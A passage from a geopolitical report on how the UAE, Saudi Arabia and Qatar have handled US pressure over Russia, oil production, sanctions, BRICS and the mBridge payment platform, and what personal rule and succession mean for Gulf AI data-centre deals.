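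Russia's veto made the result certain, so the UAE's abstention had no legal effect. But Washington wanted to show that Russia was isolated, and a close Arab partner had declined to help. Sanam Vakil of Chatham House was a little surprised, according to PassBlue's *After abstaining on a vote condemning Russia's invasion* (2022). The UAE also wanted Russia's support for a resolution extending an arms embargo to the whole Houthi movement, whose missiles and drones had killed three people in Abu Dhabi that January. Russia voted for that resolution three days after the abstention. Some diplomats suspected that the two countries had traded votes, though nobody has proved it.

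In the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, the three Gulf states were willing to criticise Russia but not to exclude it. They voted to condemn the invasion in March 2022, but abstained in April when the Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council (UN News, *UN General Assembly votes to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council*, 2022). The UAE's delegate said that international bodies were not supposed to be "a club for the like-minded" (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Text to Suspend Russian Federation from Human Rights Council*).

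In October the Gulf states voted to condemn Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions. PBS's *United Nations demands Russia reverse illegal annexations of Ukraine regions* listed their votes among the surprises. The votes came a week after the oil cut, when relations with Washington were at their worst, and the Gulf states gave up very little by casting them.

Later UN votes on Ukraine are a poor test of whether the Gulf states will defy Washington, because American policy changed. In February 2025 the US voted against Ukraine's resolution. *UN General Assembly backs resolution for lasting peace in Ukraine* (Massoud, 2026) reports that a year later the UAE, Saudi Arabia and the US all abstained on a text supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity.

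### Russian money, gold and electronics in Dubai

Because the UAE did not impose sanctions, Russians could still fly to Dubai, buy homes and register companies there. Russian officials put trade between the two countries at $9 billion in 2022, up 68 per cent in a year. Trade in gold grew fastest. Reuters found in Russian customs records that the UAE had imported 75.7 tonnes of Russian gold, worth $4.3 billion, in the year after the invasion, compared with 1.3 tonnes in 2021.

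Oil traders also moved to Dubai, many of them from Geneva after Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions. The Financial Times calculated that companies registered in the UAE bought at least 39 million tonnes of Russian oil between January and April 2023, about a third of the exports Russia declared to customs. Traders used companies, bank accounts and offices in Dubai to sell the oil to buyers in Asia, and much of it never came near the Gulf.

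Washington worried most about electronics, because Russia needed foreign chips for its missiles and drones. A trader in Dubai could import chips legally and then re-export them to Russia. The Free Russia Foundation, a Russian opposition group in Washington, found in customs data that Emirati exports of electronic parts to Russia rose more than sevenfold in 2022, to almost $283 million. Microchips accounted for $24.3 million, up from $1.6 million. In March 2023 a US Treasury official, Elizabeth Rosenberg, said some of the goods reaching Russia from the UAE were of American origin and subject to US export controls.

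Trading the goods broke American rules but not Emirati ones, because the UAE had no sanctions of its own. A Gulf state hosting American chips could likewise treat a Chinese company's use of them as a matter between Washington and that company.

### The oil cut of October 2022

OPEC+ consists of the oil exporters' group OPEC, Russia and several other producers. On 5 October 2022 its members agreed to lower their combined production target by 2 million barrels a day from November, according to the text published by Euro-Petrole. That was about 2 per cent of world supply. The International Energy Agency, which advises oil-consuming countries, explained in its *Oil Market Report* (2022) that the real reduction was only about half as large because most members were already producing below their targets.

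The table compares the IEA's production estimates for September with the new OPEC+ targets, in millions of barrels a day.

| Country | Output in September | Target from November | Cut needed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 11.03 | 10.48 | 0.55 |
| Russia | 9.74 | 10.48 | None |
| UAE | 3.45 | 3.02 | 0.43 |
| Iraq | 4.55 | 4.43 | 0.12 |
| Kuwait | 2.82 | 2.68 | 0.14 |

Russia had the same target as Saudi Arabia but did not have to cut anything, and it still benefited from the higher price. At September's export rate of 7.5 million barrels a day, each extra dollar per barrel was worth about $225 million a month to Russian sellers (7.5 million × 30).

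The White House had asked Saudi Arabia to delay the oil production cut by a month. John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, said American officials had shown the Saudis that there was "no market basis" for a cut and that Riyadh could easily wait for the next meeting. He said the Saudis knew the cut would raise Russian revenue and weaken sanctions (Fabian, 2022, *Saudi Arabia coerced OPEC+ members to cut oil production, says Biden admin*). Kirby also claimed that more than one OPEC member, none of which he would name, had privately disagreed but "felt coerced" into supporting the Saudis.

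Kirby was responding to a rare, lengthy statement in which the Saudi foreign ministry defended the cut. The ministry said the cut was meant to protect the world economy from volatile prices, and that all economic analyses showed a month's delay would do harm. It rejected any link to the war in Ukraine. *Saudi Arabia releases lengthy statement saying Biden asked for delay* (Gambrell, 2022) points out that a month's delay would have moved the cut to just before the American congressional elections of 8 November, probably too late to affect petrol prices much before the vote. Saudi officials privately called the American request for a delay a political gambit, which the White House denied. In *UAE supports statement by Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs on OPEC+ decision* (2022), the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs backed Riyadh and called the decision technical and collective.

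The IEA's figures partly support each side. Demand was weakening, and the agency lowered its forecast for 2023 demand growth by 470,000 barrels a day, partly because of the cut itself. But commercial oil stocks in developed countries were still 243 million barrels below their five-year average, which made it harder to argue that the market had too much oil.

Saudi Arabia also had a commercial reason to cut production. It was giving up about 5 per cent of its output, and the IEA found that the decision pushed up the price of Brent crude by about $14 a barrel, or 17 per cent from its September low. Even after the price eased a little, the kingdom could expect to earn more from less oil. It therefore had reason to cut without favouring Russia, though doing so meant putting its own revenue ahead of an explicit request from the United States, its protector. Unlike the embargo of 1973, the cut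 did not single out American buyers.

### The consequences that never came

Joe Biden promised "consequences" and announced a review of relations with Saudi Arabia. Officials and members of Congress discussed moving American F-16 fighters out of the kingdom, halting military assistance, and supporting a bill that would let the US sue OPEC members for fixing prices. Representative Tom Malinowski wanted to withdraw American troops and missile defences from Saudi Arabia, and also warned the UAE.

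None of this happened, and by early 2023 the administration had no plans to punish the kingdom, according to Lee and Liptak in *'There is only so much patience one can have'*. Petrol prices had stabilised and the Democrats had done better than expected in the elections, so the oil production cut had hurt Biden less than he feared. Officials also could not find a penalty that would hurt Riyadh without damaging American security. Some people close to the administration thought that stopping arms sales would push Saudi Arabia towards Russia. In November 2022 the administration had even told a court that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman should have immunity in a lawsuit over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

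The crown prince may have made threats of his own. The Hill's *US plays nice despite Saudis flexing oil power*, citing The Washington Post, reports that a leaked American intelligence document described him privately threatening to break with the US and damage its economy if Biden acted. It is unclear whether he said this to any American official, so the threat may not have affected Biden's decision.

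Riyadh had good reason to conclude that it could refuse a direct American request and keep its American protection. Washington later found Saudi neutrality useful. Saudi Arabia helped free ten foreign prisoners from Russian custody in September 2022 and hosted talks between American and Russian officials in February 2025.

### MTS Bank and the threat to other banks

Washington had more success with one bank. The UAE's central bank licensed a branch of Russia's MTS Bank in Abu Dhabi in 2022. In late January 2023 a senior US Treasury official, Brian Nelson, visited the UAE and warned companies and banks about helping Russia evade sanctions. The licence was still in place on 24 February, when the US and Britain sanctioned MTS Bank. The central bank cancelled the licence five weeks later.

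In *CBUAE revokes the licence of MTS Bank Branch in Abu Dhabi* (2023), the Central Bank of the UAE cited "the sanctions risks associated with the bank after the designation". It did not criticise the invasion or object to Russian banks in general. The branch had six months to close, during which it could not open new accounts and could use the central bank's payment systems only to settle existing obligations. MTS Bank promised to keep its customers' money safe during that period, according to Cyprus Mail's *UAE cancels licence for Russia's sanctioned MTS Bank* (2023).

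Emirati regulators had a strong reason to close a small Russian branch. Keeping it open put Emirati banks' access to dollar payments at risk. A foreign bank usually makes these payments through a correspondent account, which it holds at an American bank. The UAE fixes its currency to the dollar and sells most of its oil in dollars, so an Emirati bank that lost its correspondent accounts would lose much of its international business.

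On 22 December 2023, Biden extended the threat with an executive order that allowed the Treasury to impose secondary sanctions on any foreign bank that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The Treasury could cut off the bank's correspondent accounts or freeze its American assets without proving that the bank knew what the payment was for.

Bankers now had to worry about ordinary-looking payments for machine parts or electronics. In March 2024 Reuters reported, citing trading sources, that First Abu Dhabi Bank and Dubai Islamic Bank had suspended several accounts linked to trade in Russian goods. Banks were also asking customers for written guarantees that nobody on an American blacklist was involved, and Russian oil companies were waiting weeks or months for payment. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs First Abu Dhabi Bank, also chairs G42.

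Sanctions were probably not the only reason for this caution. From March 2022 to February 2024 the UAE was on the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, and Emirati banks were checking their customers more carefully to help get the country off the list. But the new restrictions came within about three months of Biden's order, which suggests that the threat of secondary sanctions was the main cause.

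Curbs on re-exports are harder to judge. American, British and EU officials visited the UAE together in September 2023 to ask it to stop shipments of goods that could help the Russian military, and Bloomberg reported that the UAE was considering export licences for chips and similar electronics. The US was still adding Emirati trading companies to its sanctions lists in 2024, which suggests that the trade had shrunk or changed hands but had not ended. Traders can get around sanctions more easily than banks, because registering a new company in Dubai is far easier than getting a new banking licence.

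Penalties aimed at named banks and firms therefore achieved much more than general appeals, which had little effect. The visits may have made the later threats believable. Even so, the UAE closed only one bank and left the rest of the Russian business community in place.

### Why the UAE left OPEC

The UAE left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, three days after announcing the decision. According to Qazinform's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC & OPEC+* (2026), the UAE had been in OPEC since 1967, and its officials had joined an online meeting with Russia, Saudi Arabia and five other producers weeks before the exit. Leaving ended the UAE's formal cooperation with Russia on oil production. Saudi Arabia stayed in both groups, and Qatar had left OPEC in 2019.

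The UAE's own interests explain its exit from OPEC and OPEC+ well enough, though Reuters' *UAE leaves OPEC and OPEC+* (2026) called it a big win for Donald Trump, who had long accused OPEC of inflating prices. The UAE had spent heavily on new wells and wanted to be able to produce 5 million barrels a day by 2027, but OPEC+ targets kept much of its capacity idle. In October 2022 the IEA put Emirati capacity at 4.1 million barrels a day, so the new target of 3.02 million left about 26 per cent unused, compared with about 14 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

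The UAE's relations with Riyadh had also worsened. *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) argues that years of growing tension had signalled the UAE's decision to leave OPEC. The day before the announcement, presidential adviser Anwar Gargash complained that the other Gulf states had given weak political and military support against Iranian attacks. ADNOC head Sultan al-Jaber said the exit was not directed against any country, according to Hindustan Times.

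Leaving OPEC did little harm at the time. The war had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, so the UAE could not have exported much more oil whatever its quota. Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* reports that the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected almost no effect on the market in 2026 but a greater risk of oversupply afterwards. The energy minister said the UAE had not consulted other countries, according to Gulf News' *5 reasons why UAE's exit from OPEC, OPEC+ is big* (2026).

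The exit makes the UAE less likely to cut production alongside Russia again, but it did not bring the country into the sanctions. It also shows how quickly Abu Dhabi can leave an arrangement that no longer suits it, which is a reason for caution about any long-term promise it makes to Washington or Beijing over data centres.

### From bank accounts to data centres

Chip licences resemble the threat against Emirati banks, because they let Washington deny a named company something it badly needs. If the US identified a Chinese customer at G42 or Humain and threatened to stop chip deliveries, the company would probably close that customer's account. A request that the UAE or Saudi Arabia join sanctions on China would be much more likely to fail.

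Five weeks was quick for a bank regulator but would be slow during an AI takeoff, since about 3,300 chips could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in that time. Washington would need a prior agreement that operators would suspend a suspect customer within hours and investigate afterwards. Threatening the operator would also work better than threatening the customer, because a Chinese customer could return under a new name, as traders in Dubai can, but the operator could not abandon its data centre.

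The Russian case is an imperfect guide because the Gulf states risked so little by staying neutral. Russia did not threaten them, and it had little to gain from punishing the UAE over one bank branch while it needed Dubai for so much else. China's trade with the UAE is about $100 billion a year, more than ten times Russia's in 2022, so Beijing could do the UAE serious economic harm over even a small concession to Washington.

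Washington also never punished the Saudi or Emirati state for staying neutral. American leaders did not think petrol prices before an election were worth a break with Riyadh, but they might judge differently if they believed Gulf computing power was helping China overtake the US in AI. A Gulf ruler who expected the same leniency as in 2022 could badly underestimate how harshly Washington would respond.

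## BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and mBridge

Emirati banks gave in to American pressure over Russia because they depended on access to dollars. The UAE has been trying to reduce that dependence. It has joined BRICS, a group of large developing countries that regularly condemns American sanctions, and helped build mBridge, a platform on which banks pay each other without using dollars. Saudi Arabia has explored both more cautiously. All three Gulf states also have ties to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic body led by China and Russia. These connections might help a Gulf state keep paying for Chinese goods if Washington cut off one or two of its banks, but they offer very little protection against broader financial sanctions.

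### Who belongs to what

| As of late 2026 | BRICS | SCO | mBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Member since 2024 | Dialogue partner | Founding participant, live since November 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Invited in 2023, has not confirmed joining | Dialogue partner | Ended its participation in May 2025 |
| Qatar | Not a member | Dialogue partner | Not a participant |

Saudi Arabia has left its BRICS invitation open for three years. In October 2024 Russia's foreign ministry withdrew a statement calling the kingdom a member, and the Saudi foreign minister promised only a stronger partnership, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The BRICS website listed Saudi Arabia as a member in 2025, but two people with direct knowledge of Saudi policy told Reuters that it had not joined. Riyadh was negotiating with Washington and did not want to anger it, according to TimesLIVE's *Saudi Arabia sits on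 fence over Brics* (2025).

DW reported that Saudi Arabia's BRICS status was still ambiguous before the New Delhi summit of September 2026. An introduction to the summit's declaration, reposted as *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), counts eleven members but names only ten, leaving out Saudi Arabia. The ambiguity suits Riyadh, which can send officials to meetings without signing anything Washington might object to.

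### What members owe one another

BRICS members have no duty to defend one another or to keep their banks open to a member under sanctions. In New Delhi they condemned secondary sanctions without naming the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *BRICS backs local currency transfers, flags 'indiscriminate' tariffs and sanctions*. Their task force was still exploring how to link national payment systems.

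Iran's membership in BRICS and the SCO did not stop it from attacking the UAE, a fellow BRICS member. The BRICS summit in New Delhi reached consensus only after negotiations over the two countries' differences, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026).

BRICS has some money to lend through the New Development Bank and the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, which its five original members set up in 2015. Under the arrangement, they promised to lend one another dollars in an emergency, up to a total of $100 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the bank as undercapitalised. The bank raises much of its money from international investors, and in March 2022 it suspended new business in Russia, one of its founders. A Gulf state under American sanctions could expect similar caution.

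The SCO offers the Gulf states even less. Its ten members said in September 2026 that it was not a military or political bloc (Savage Minds, *SCO Summit*, 2026). They also left plans for a development bank unsettled (Bland, *SCO Summit Delivers Institutional Reform but Leaves Development Bank Unsettled*, 2026). The three Gulf states are among the fifteen dialogue partners listed in Soha's *Sau hội nghị SCO, một bản đồ quyền lực mới*, a Vietnamese report on the summit. Partners can join discussions, but the members make the decisions.

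Joining BRICS can even lead to American punishment. Donald Trump has threatened 100 per cent tariffs on members that support a currency to replace the dollar (Sharma, 2026, *Saudi Arabia exits China-backed mBridge cross-border currency platform*).

### How a dollar sanction reaches a Gulf bank

Suppose an importer in Dubai owes a Chinese manufacturer $1.5 million for machine parts. The importer's bank takes about 5.5 million dirhams from the importer's account and has to deliver dollars, which it keeps in a correspondent account at a bank in New York. It sends the New York bank an instruction, usually over SWIFT, a messaging network based in Belgium that carries instructions but no money. The New York bank deducts the dollars from the correspondent account and sends them through an American clearing system to a second New York bank, where the manufacturer's Chinese bank has an account. The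 Chinese bank then pays the manufacturer.

Neither company is American and the parts never enter the United States, but the payment passes through two banks that must obey American law. The banks check the names against the Treasury's sanctions lists and must freeze or reject a forbidden payment.

The Treasury can also cut off the Emirati bank's correspondent accounts, as it threatened to do over Russia. It can do this even if the offending payment was in dirhams or yuan, so avoiding dollars for one transaction does not protect the bank.

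### An mBridge payment from dirhams to yuan

On mBridge, central banks issue digital versions of their own currencies to commercial banks, and a shared ledger records who holds them. Suppose the importer's bill is now for 10 million yuan, or about 5.4 million dirhams at mid-2026 exchange rates.

1. The importer's bank takes 5.4 million dirhams from the importer's account. It gives up the same amount of its reserves at the Central Bank of the UAE, which issues it digital dirhams on the platform.
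2. The bank exchanges the digital dirhams for 10 million digital yuan with another bank on the platform. The ledger completes both halves of the trade together or not at all, so neither bank can take the other's money and fail to pay.
3. The importer's bank sends the digital yuan to the manufacturer's bank in China, and the transfer takes seconds.
4. The manufacturer's bank exchanges the digital yuan for ordinary reserves at the People's Bank of China and credits the manufacturer with 10 million yuan.

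A payment made over mBridge does not pass through a correspondent account in New York, so no American bank can block or report it. Crypto Valley Journal's *China-led CBDC platform mBridge surpasses $55 billion in volume* explains that Western politicians worried about the platform because governments enforce sanctions mainly through correspondent banks.

Washington could still learn about the payment from informants, intercepted messages or customs records, and then threaten the Emirati bank's dollar accounts. Chinese banks fear the same threat, and several large ones restricted payments from Russia in 2024 after Joe Biden's order on secondary sanctions.

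The exchange in step 2 is another weak point, because it requires someone willing to accept dirhams. The UAE can earn yuan by selling oil for them, but China sells the UAE more than it buys, so those earnings would not cover all of the UAE's imports from China. The UAE can also borrow up to 35 billion yuan (about $5.2 billion) under an agreement the two central banks renewed in November 2023, but that is less than three weeks of trade between the two countries.

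Using the platform would also make the UAE more dependent on China, which developed the technology and controls the supply of digital yuan. An importer who used the platform to escape American sanctions would need Beijing's continued goodwill. The opinion article in The National argues that a country that adds partners may only be dividing its dependence among them.

### Mostly payments between China and Hong Kong

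The central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the UAE started mBridge in 2021 with the Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based institution that serves central banks. Macau went live in 2026, and the Bank of Mongolia says it has joined as a full member.

By November 2025 mBridge had handled more than 4,000 payments worth $55.5 billion, according to Atlantic Council figures that Reuters reported in January 2026 and ARY News' *mBridge* carried. About 95 per cent of the value was in digital yuan, so all other currencies combined, including the dirham, made up less than $3 billion. Most of the payments were between Hong Kong and mainland China, according to Ledger Insights' *Macau goes live on mBridge cross border CBDC platform*. The total therefore gives little idea of how much Gulf trade uses the platform.

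mBridge is growing quickly. By late June 2026 it had handled more than 600 billion yuan ($88.6 billion) in total, as Wu (2026) reported in *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform's largest transfers yet*. That month the Bank of China, a large state-owned commercial bank, made a single payment of $1.7 billion, about 2 per cent of that total, so the platform can evidently carry large sums. But CHIPS, one of the two main American clearing systems for large payments, settles well over $1 trillion on an average day, more than ten times what mBridge has handled since it began.

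The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) left mBridge in October 2024. Its head at the time, Agustín Carstens, said it had "graduated out" and denied any political motive. The US had reportedly lobbied it to leave (Ma, 2026, *China suffers another setback in effort to de-dollarize global finance*). The exit came a week after Vladimir Putin proposed a "BRICS Bridge" for payments at a summit in Kazan. Carstens said mBridge was not that bridge and that the BIS could not work with countries under international sanctions. The timing makes a purely technical explanation hard to believe. Those who took over the project kept it running, so Washington's reported lobbying made mBridge somewhat less respectable but did not stop it.

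Saudi Arabia left mBridge so quietly that the Financial Times and the South China Morning Post still counted it as a participant in the summer of 2026. In September 2026 its central bank said it had finished a trial on 13 May 2025 and was no longer taking part. The trial used a test environment and moved no real money, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

Donald Trump arrived in Riyadh on the day the trial ended, which could be a coincidence. One person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it would be inaccurate to link the exit to American pressure. Others said Saudi Arabia no longer wanted to be publicly involved but was still engaging with the project discreetly. If they are right, Riyadh is treating mBridge much as it treats BRICS, keeping the contacts while avoiding public membership.

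Qatar has a smaller connection through a separate platform for digital-yuan payments, which China launched in June 2026. A bank operating in Qatar was among the 26 that signed up, according to *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform* (Li, 2026). This gives some customers in Qatar another way to pay in yuan, but it does not commit the Qatari government to anything.

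### What stays in dollars

All three Gulf states fix their currencies to the dollar. The UAE's central bank, for example, keeps the exchange rate at 3.6725 dirhams to the dollar. To hold that rate, it must have dollars to sell whenever people want to sell dirhams. Its reserves were about $270 billion in April 2026 (Ma, 2026, *UAE officials reportedly warned they may be forced to use yuan*). If the public feared American sanctions, many people would try to exchange their dirhams at once, and they would want dollars rather than digital yuan.

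Washington could also freeze part of the reserves. In 2022 the US and its allies froze about $300 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. Russia was a leading member of both BRICS and the SCO, and neither body could get the money released.

Investments abroad are even larger than the reserves. The Commerce Department estimates Emirati direct investment in the US at more than $1 trillion, over eleven times the total value mBridge had handled by June 2026. Saudi Arabia held more than $120 billion in US government bonds throughout 2025, according to the US Treasury. A Gulf state could sell some of these assets before a confrontation, but large sales would push down prices and alert Washington.

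Oil also ties the Gulf to the dollar, because sellers almost always price it in dollars. A buyer can agree a dollar price and pay the equivalent in yuan, which avoids the New York banks. The seller can easily spend that yuan on Chinese goods but cannot freely invest it or move it out of China, because Beijing controls the flow of capital.

### Oil and gas for yuan

The yuan sales that companies have announced are tiny. In March 2023 the Shanghai Petroleum and Natural Gas Exchange reported China's first purchase of imported liquefied natural gas in yuan, about 65,000 tonnes from the UAE. That was one ship's cargo, and less than a thousandth of the gas China imported by sea that year. In October 2023 the exchange reported that PetroChina had used digital yuan to buy a million barrels of crude from a seller it did not name. China imported 11.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to Meiton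 and Jerdén, so a million barrels is about two hours of imports at that rate.

Saudi Arabia has considered pricing some of its oil for China in yuan since at least 2022. None of the three Gulf governments publishes its oil sales by currency, so yuan sales could be larger than publicly known. But a government that wanted to promote an alternative to the dollar would have had good reason to announce large sales.

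In April 2026, the head of the UAE's central bank raised the idea of a swap line with officials from the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve. Under a swap line, two central banks exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange. Emirati officials warned that if the country ran short of dollars, it might have to use yuan or other currencies for oil sales, according to *U.A.E. Asks U.S. About a Wartime Financial Lifeline*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. The report gives no evidence for claims that the UAE increased its yuan oil sales in 2026.

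Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported a currency swap with the UAE, but the administration cannot make the Federal Reserve agree to one, according to Semafor's *Questions swirl over UAE currency swap* (2026). In May the Emirati trade minister confirmed the talks and denied that his country wanted a bailout. The two sides had not yet set terms, according to the Particle.news summary *UAE Confirms Talks With U.S. on Dollar Swap Line*.

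Responsible Statecraft's *UAE's dollar swap threats show how brittle these US alliances can be* argues that the UAE did not need the money and wanted something in return for coming under fire in an American war. The UAE's $270 billion in reserves supports this reading, although a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz could have drained them. Either way, the UAE used its ties with China to strengthen its request for dollars, much as G42 had used its Chinese connections to get American chips.

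### How large a shock these ties could cover

mBridge could help if Washington cut off one Emirati bank or blocked payments for certain Chinese goods. The government could give this business to a small bank with no American accounts to lose. China did something similar with Bank of Kunlun, which continued to handle payments for Iranian oil after the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2012.

Moving all of the UAE's trade with China onto mBridge would be much harder. That trade is worth about $100 billion a year, or roughly $8 billion a month, while the platform averaged less than $5 billion a month between November 2025 and June 2026. The software could probably handle nearly three times the traffic, but the UAE would run short of yuan unless China used the currency to buy far more oil or lent far more than the current agreement allows.

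If Washington froze Emirati reserves or cut off the country's biggest banks, the UAE could still use mBridge to pay for some Chinese imports, but mBridge could not protect its currency, banks or US investments. Beijing might lend the UAE money, but no BRICS or SCO agreement requires it to. The UAE may get more protection from its US investments, which could deter a full financial attack, than from mBridge.

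A payment system cannot supply chips that Washington bars from export. G42 could offer to pay Nvidia in yuan, but Nvidia would still need American permission to ship the chips. In a confrontation with Washington, mBridge would be most useful to a Gulf data centre for buying Huawei's systems, if China had enough of them to export.

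## Personal rule and succession

In the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, a few members of the ruling families make the final decisions about payments, weapons and data centres. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed directs AI policy in Abu Dhabi, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman directs it in Saudi Arabia. Qatar's emir appoints the people who run the state's AI investments. No parliament can make a new ruler keep his predecessor's agreements, and Qatar abolished elections to its legislative council in 2024. A foreign company can often take a dispute to arbitration abroad, but winning damages years later would not replace computing power it lost during an AI takeoff. Agreements meant to last for decades therefore depend on the continued support of the people who made them and, later, of their successors.

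### Who decides on AI

Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman and the national security adviser, is also a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairs the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. The state news agency, WAM, calls the council Abu Dhabi's "supreme authority" for AI projects, investment and research (*In presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs*, 2026). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, is a member, so the company's two top leaders help set the policy that governs it.

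Tahnoon also chairs MGX, International Holding Company and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund worth about $1 trillion, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026). The Week's *Who is Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan?* (2026) relays reports that he and Qatar's prime minister led the repair of relations with Iran in spring 2026. The UAE denied reports that it had sent Tehran $3 billion as part of the effort.

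An American official who reaches Tahnoon can discuss chips, investment and security in one conversation. If they disagree, the official can appeal only to the UAE's president, Tahnoon's brother. The two governments have begun building some contacts at lower levels. In July 2026 they agreed to set up a joint task force on military AI in Abu Dhabi, but it will have only about 20 members, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council meets* (2026).

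Tahnoon can also lose his posts. In January 2026 Abu Dhabi moved ADQ, a $263 billion fund that he chaired, into a new company under Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed, the president's son. Charter97's *В ОАЭ готовятся к смене поколений* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes this as a generational change. But Tahnoon kept his AI businesses, and ADQ's former head moved to Lunate, the company that had taken over G42's Chinese shares. If the president dismissed Tahnoon, ownership would be harder to resolve, because G42's parent company is Tahnoon's private firm. Different people could then control the UAE's AI policy and its main AI company.

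Mohammed bin Salman has even more power within his own country. He chairs both the Public Investment Fund and Humain, and has been prime minister since 2022. King Salman renewed the cabinet under him in August 2026, as The National's *Saudi King reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026) reports. Abu Dhabi has spread its AI work across a university, a research laboratory and MGX, while Riyadh runs its own through Humain, EnterpriseAM notes. The crown prince's half-brother, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, oversees electricity as energy minister and took over the industry ministry in July, according to Arab News' *King Salman issues royal decrees* (2026).

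The crown prince could move money away from Humain without asking a legislature, and he has growing reason to cut spending. An Economist article of October 2026, which Minval Politika carried in Russian, reports that the International Monetary Fund now expects the Saudi economy to shrink by 3.3 per cent in 2026. A year earlier the fund had forecast growth of 4 per cent. Foreign direct investment is about a third of the crown prince's target of $100 billion a year.

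Power in Qatar is just as personal, but the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad, has no deputy with a portfolio like Tahnoon's. Qai, the state's AI company, belongs to the Qatar Investment Authority, which has more than $580 billion in assets. In March 2026 Tamim renewed the authority's board under the central bank governor and changed only one member, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *أمير قطر يعيد تشكيل مجلس إدارة الصندوق السيادي* (2026). In November he also reconstituted the board of the state energy company, according to The Peninsula's *Amir issues decision reconstituting QatarEnergy board* (2026). A foreign partner in Qatar would deal with several ministers and officials, any of whom the emir can replace by decree.

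### The rules of succession and the present heirs

| State | Ruler in late 2026 | Heir | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, president and ruler of Abu Dhabi | In Abu Dhabi, his son Sheikh Khaled | Abu Dhabi's ruler names its crown prince; the rulers of the seven emirates elect the president for five years |
| Saudi Arabia | King Salman, aged 90 | His son Mohammed bin Salman, aged 41 | The king chooses a crown prince from the founder's male descendants, and a council of princes approves the choice |
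| Qatar | Sheikh Tamim | None named | The emir names one of his sons, or another relative if he has no son |

The seven Emirati rulers have always elected Abu Dhabi's ruler as president, so Khaled is likely to be the next president, though the constitution does not guarantee this. In Qatar, Tamim's half-brother Sheikh Abdullah bin Hamad is deputy emir and was still carrying out official duties in November 2026, according to The Peninsula's *Deputy Amir receives credentials of six new ambassadors* (2026). His post does not make him heir, and Tamim could later name one of his own sons.

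Saudi Arabia's most likely succession, from King Salman to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, would probably also be the least disruptive, because the crown prince has run the country for years. If he died before the king, the outcome would be much harder to predict, because nobody is next in line after him. Since 2017, Saudi law has required the king and crown prince to come from different branches of the family once the founder's own sons no longer rule. As king, Mohammed would therefore have to choose an heir other than his own sons and brothers, or change the law.

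### What earlier successions changed

Sheikh Hamad bin Khalifa took power in Qatar in June 1995 by overthrowing his father. He kept the gas ventures that Qatar had already formed with foreign companies, and they began shipping to Japan within two years. He changed foreign policy much more, founding Al Jazeera, letting Israel open a trade office in Doha and building the air base at Al Udeid. The deposed emir still controlled state funds abroad, and the new government went to court to recover them. A similar dispute in Abu Dhabi could tie up the funds that own shares in American AI companies.

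Hamad abdicated in June 2013 in favour of Tamim, his fourth son. *Qatar anuncia morte do antigo emir xeque Hamad* (2026), Observador's obituary of Hamad, who died in July 2026, says that Hamad's policies continued under Tamim and contributed to the blockade of Qatar by its neighbours. Sheikh Hamad bin Jassim, who had been prime minister, foreign minister and head of the investment authority, lost all three posts within weeks of the abdication. The authority kept its foreign investments, but partners who had relied on his word had to start again with someone else.

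Saudi Arabia changed course more sharply in 2015. King Abdullah died that January, and by the end of March his successor, Salman, had begun a war in Yemen and put the Public Investment Fund under a council chaired by his son Mohammed. American arms contracts continued. In June 2017 Mohammed replaced his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince, and the relationship American officials had spent years building with bin Nayef was suddenly of little use. Bin Nayef had been Washington's closest Saudi partner against terrorism, and the CIA had given him a medal four months earlier.

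That November the Saudi government detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel, and accused them of corruption. The attorney general later said settlements had brought in more than 400 billion riyals ($106 billion), but the government never published accounts that outsiders could check. The detainees included Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a large investor in American companies, and members of the family behind the Saudi Binladin Group, a construction company in which the state then took a stake.

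The detentions did not lead to widespread cancellation of foreign contracts, but foreign companies could still find that their Saudi partner had a new owner or was being detained in a hotel. Foreign direct investment in the kingdom fell from $7.5 billion in 2016 to $1.4 billion in 2017, according to the UN's trade and development body, though most of 2017 had passed before the arrests. The precedent suggests that an American company hosting compute there may be less likely to lose its chips than its local partner is to lose control of the building that houses them.

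The crown prince also treated new and existing business differently in a 2018 dispute with Canada. After Canada criticised the arrest of activists, Saudi Arabia expelled the Canadian ambassador and froze new trade and investment, but it kept taking delivery of Canadian armoured vehicles under a 2014 contract.

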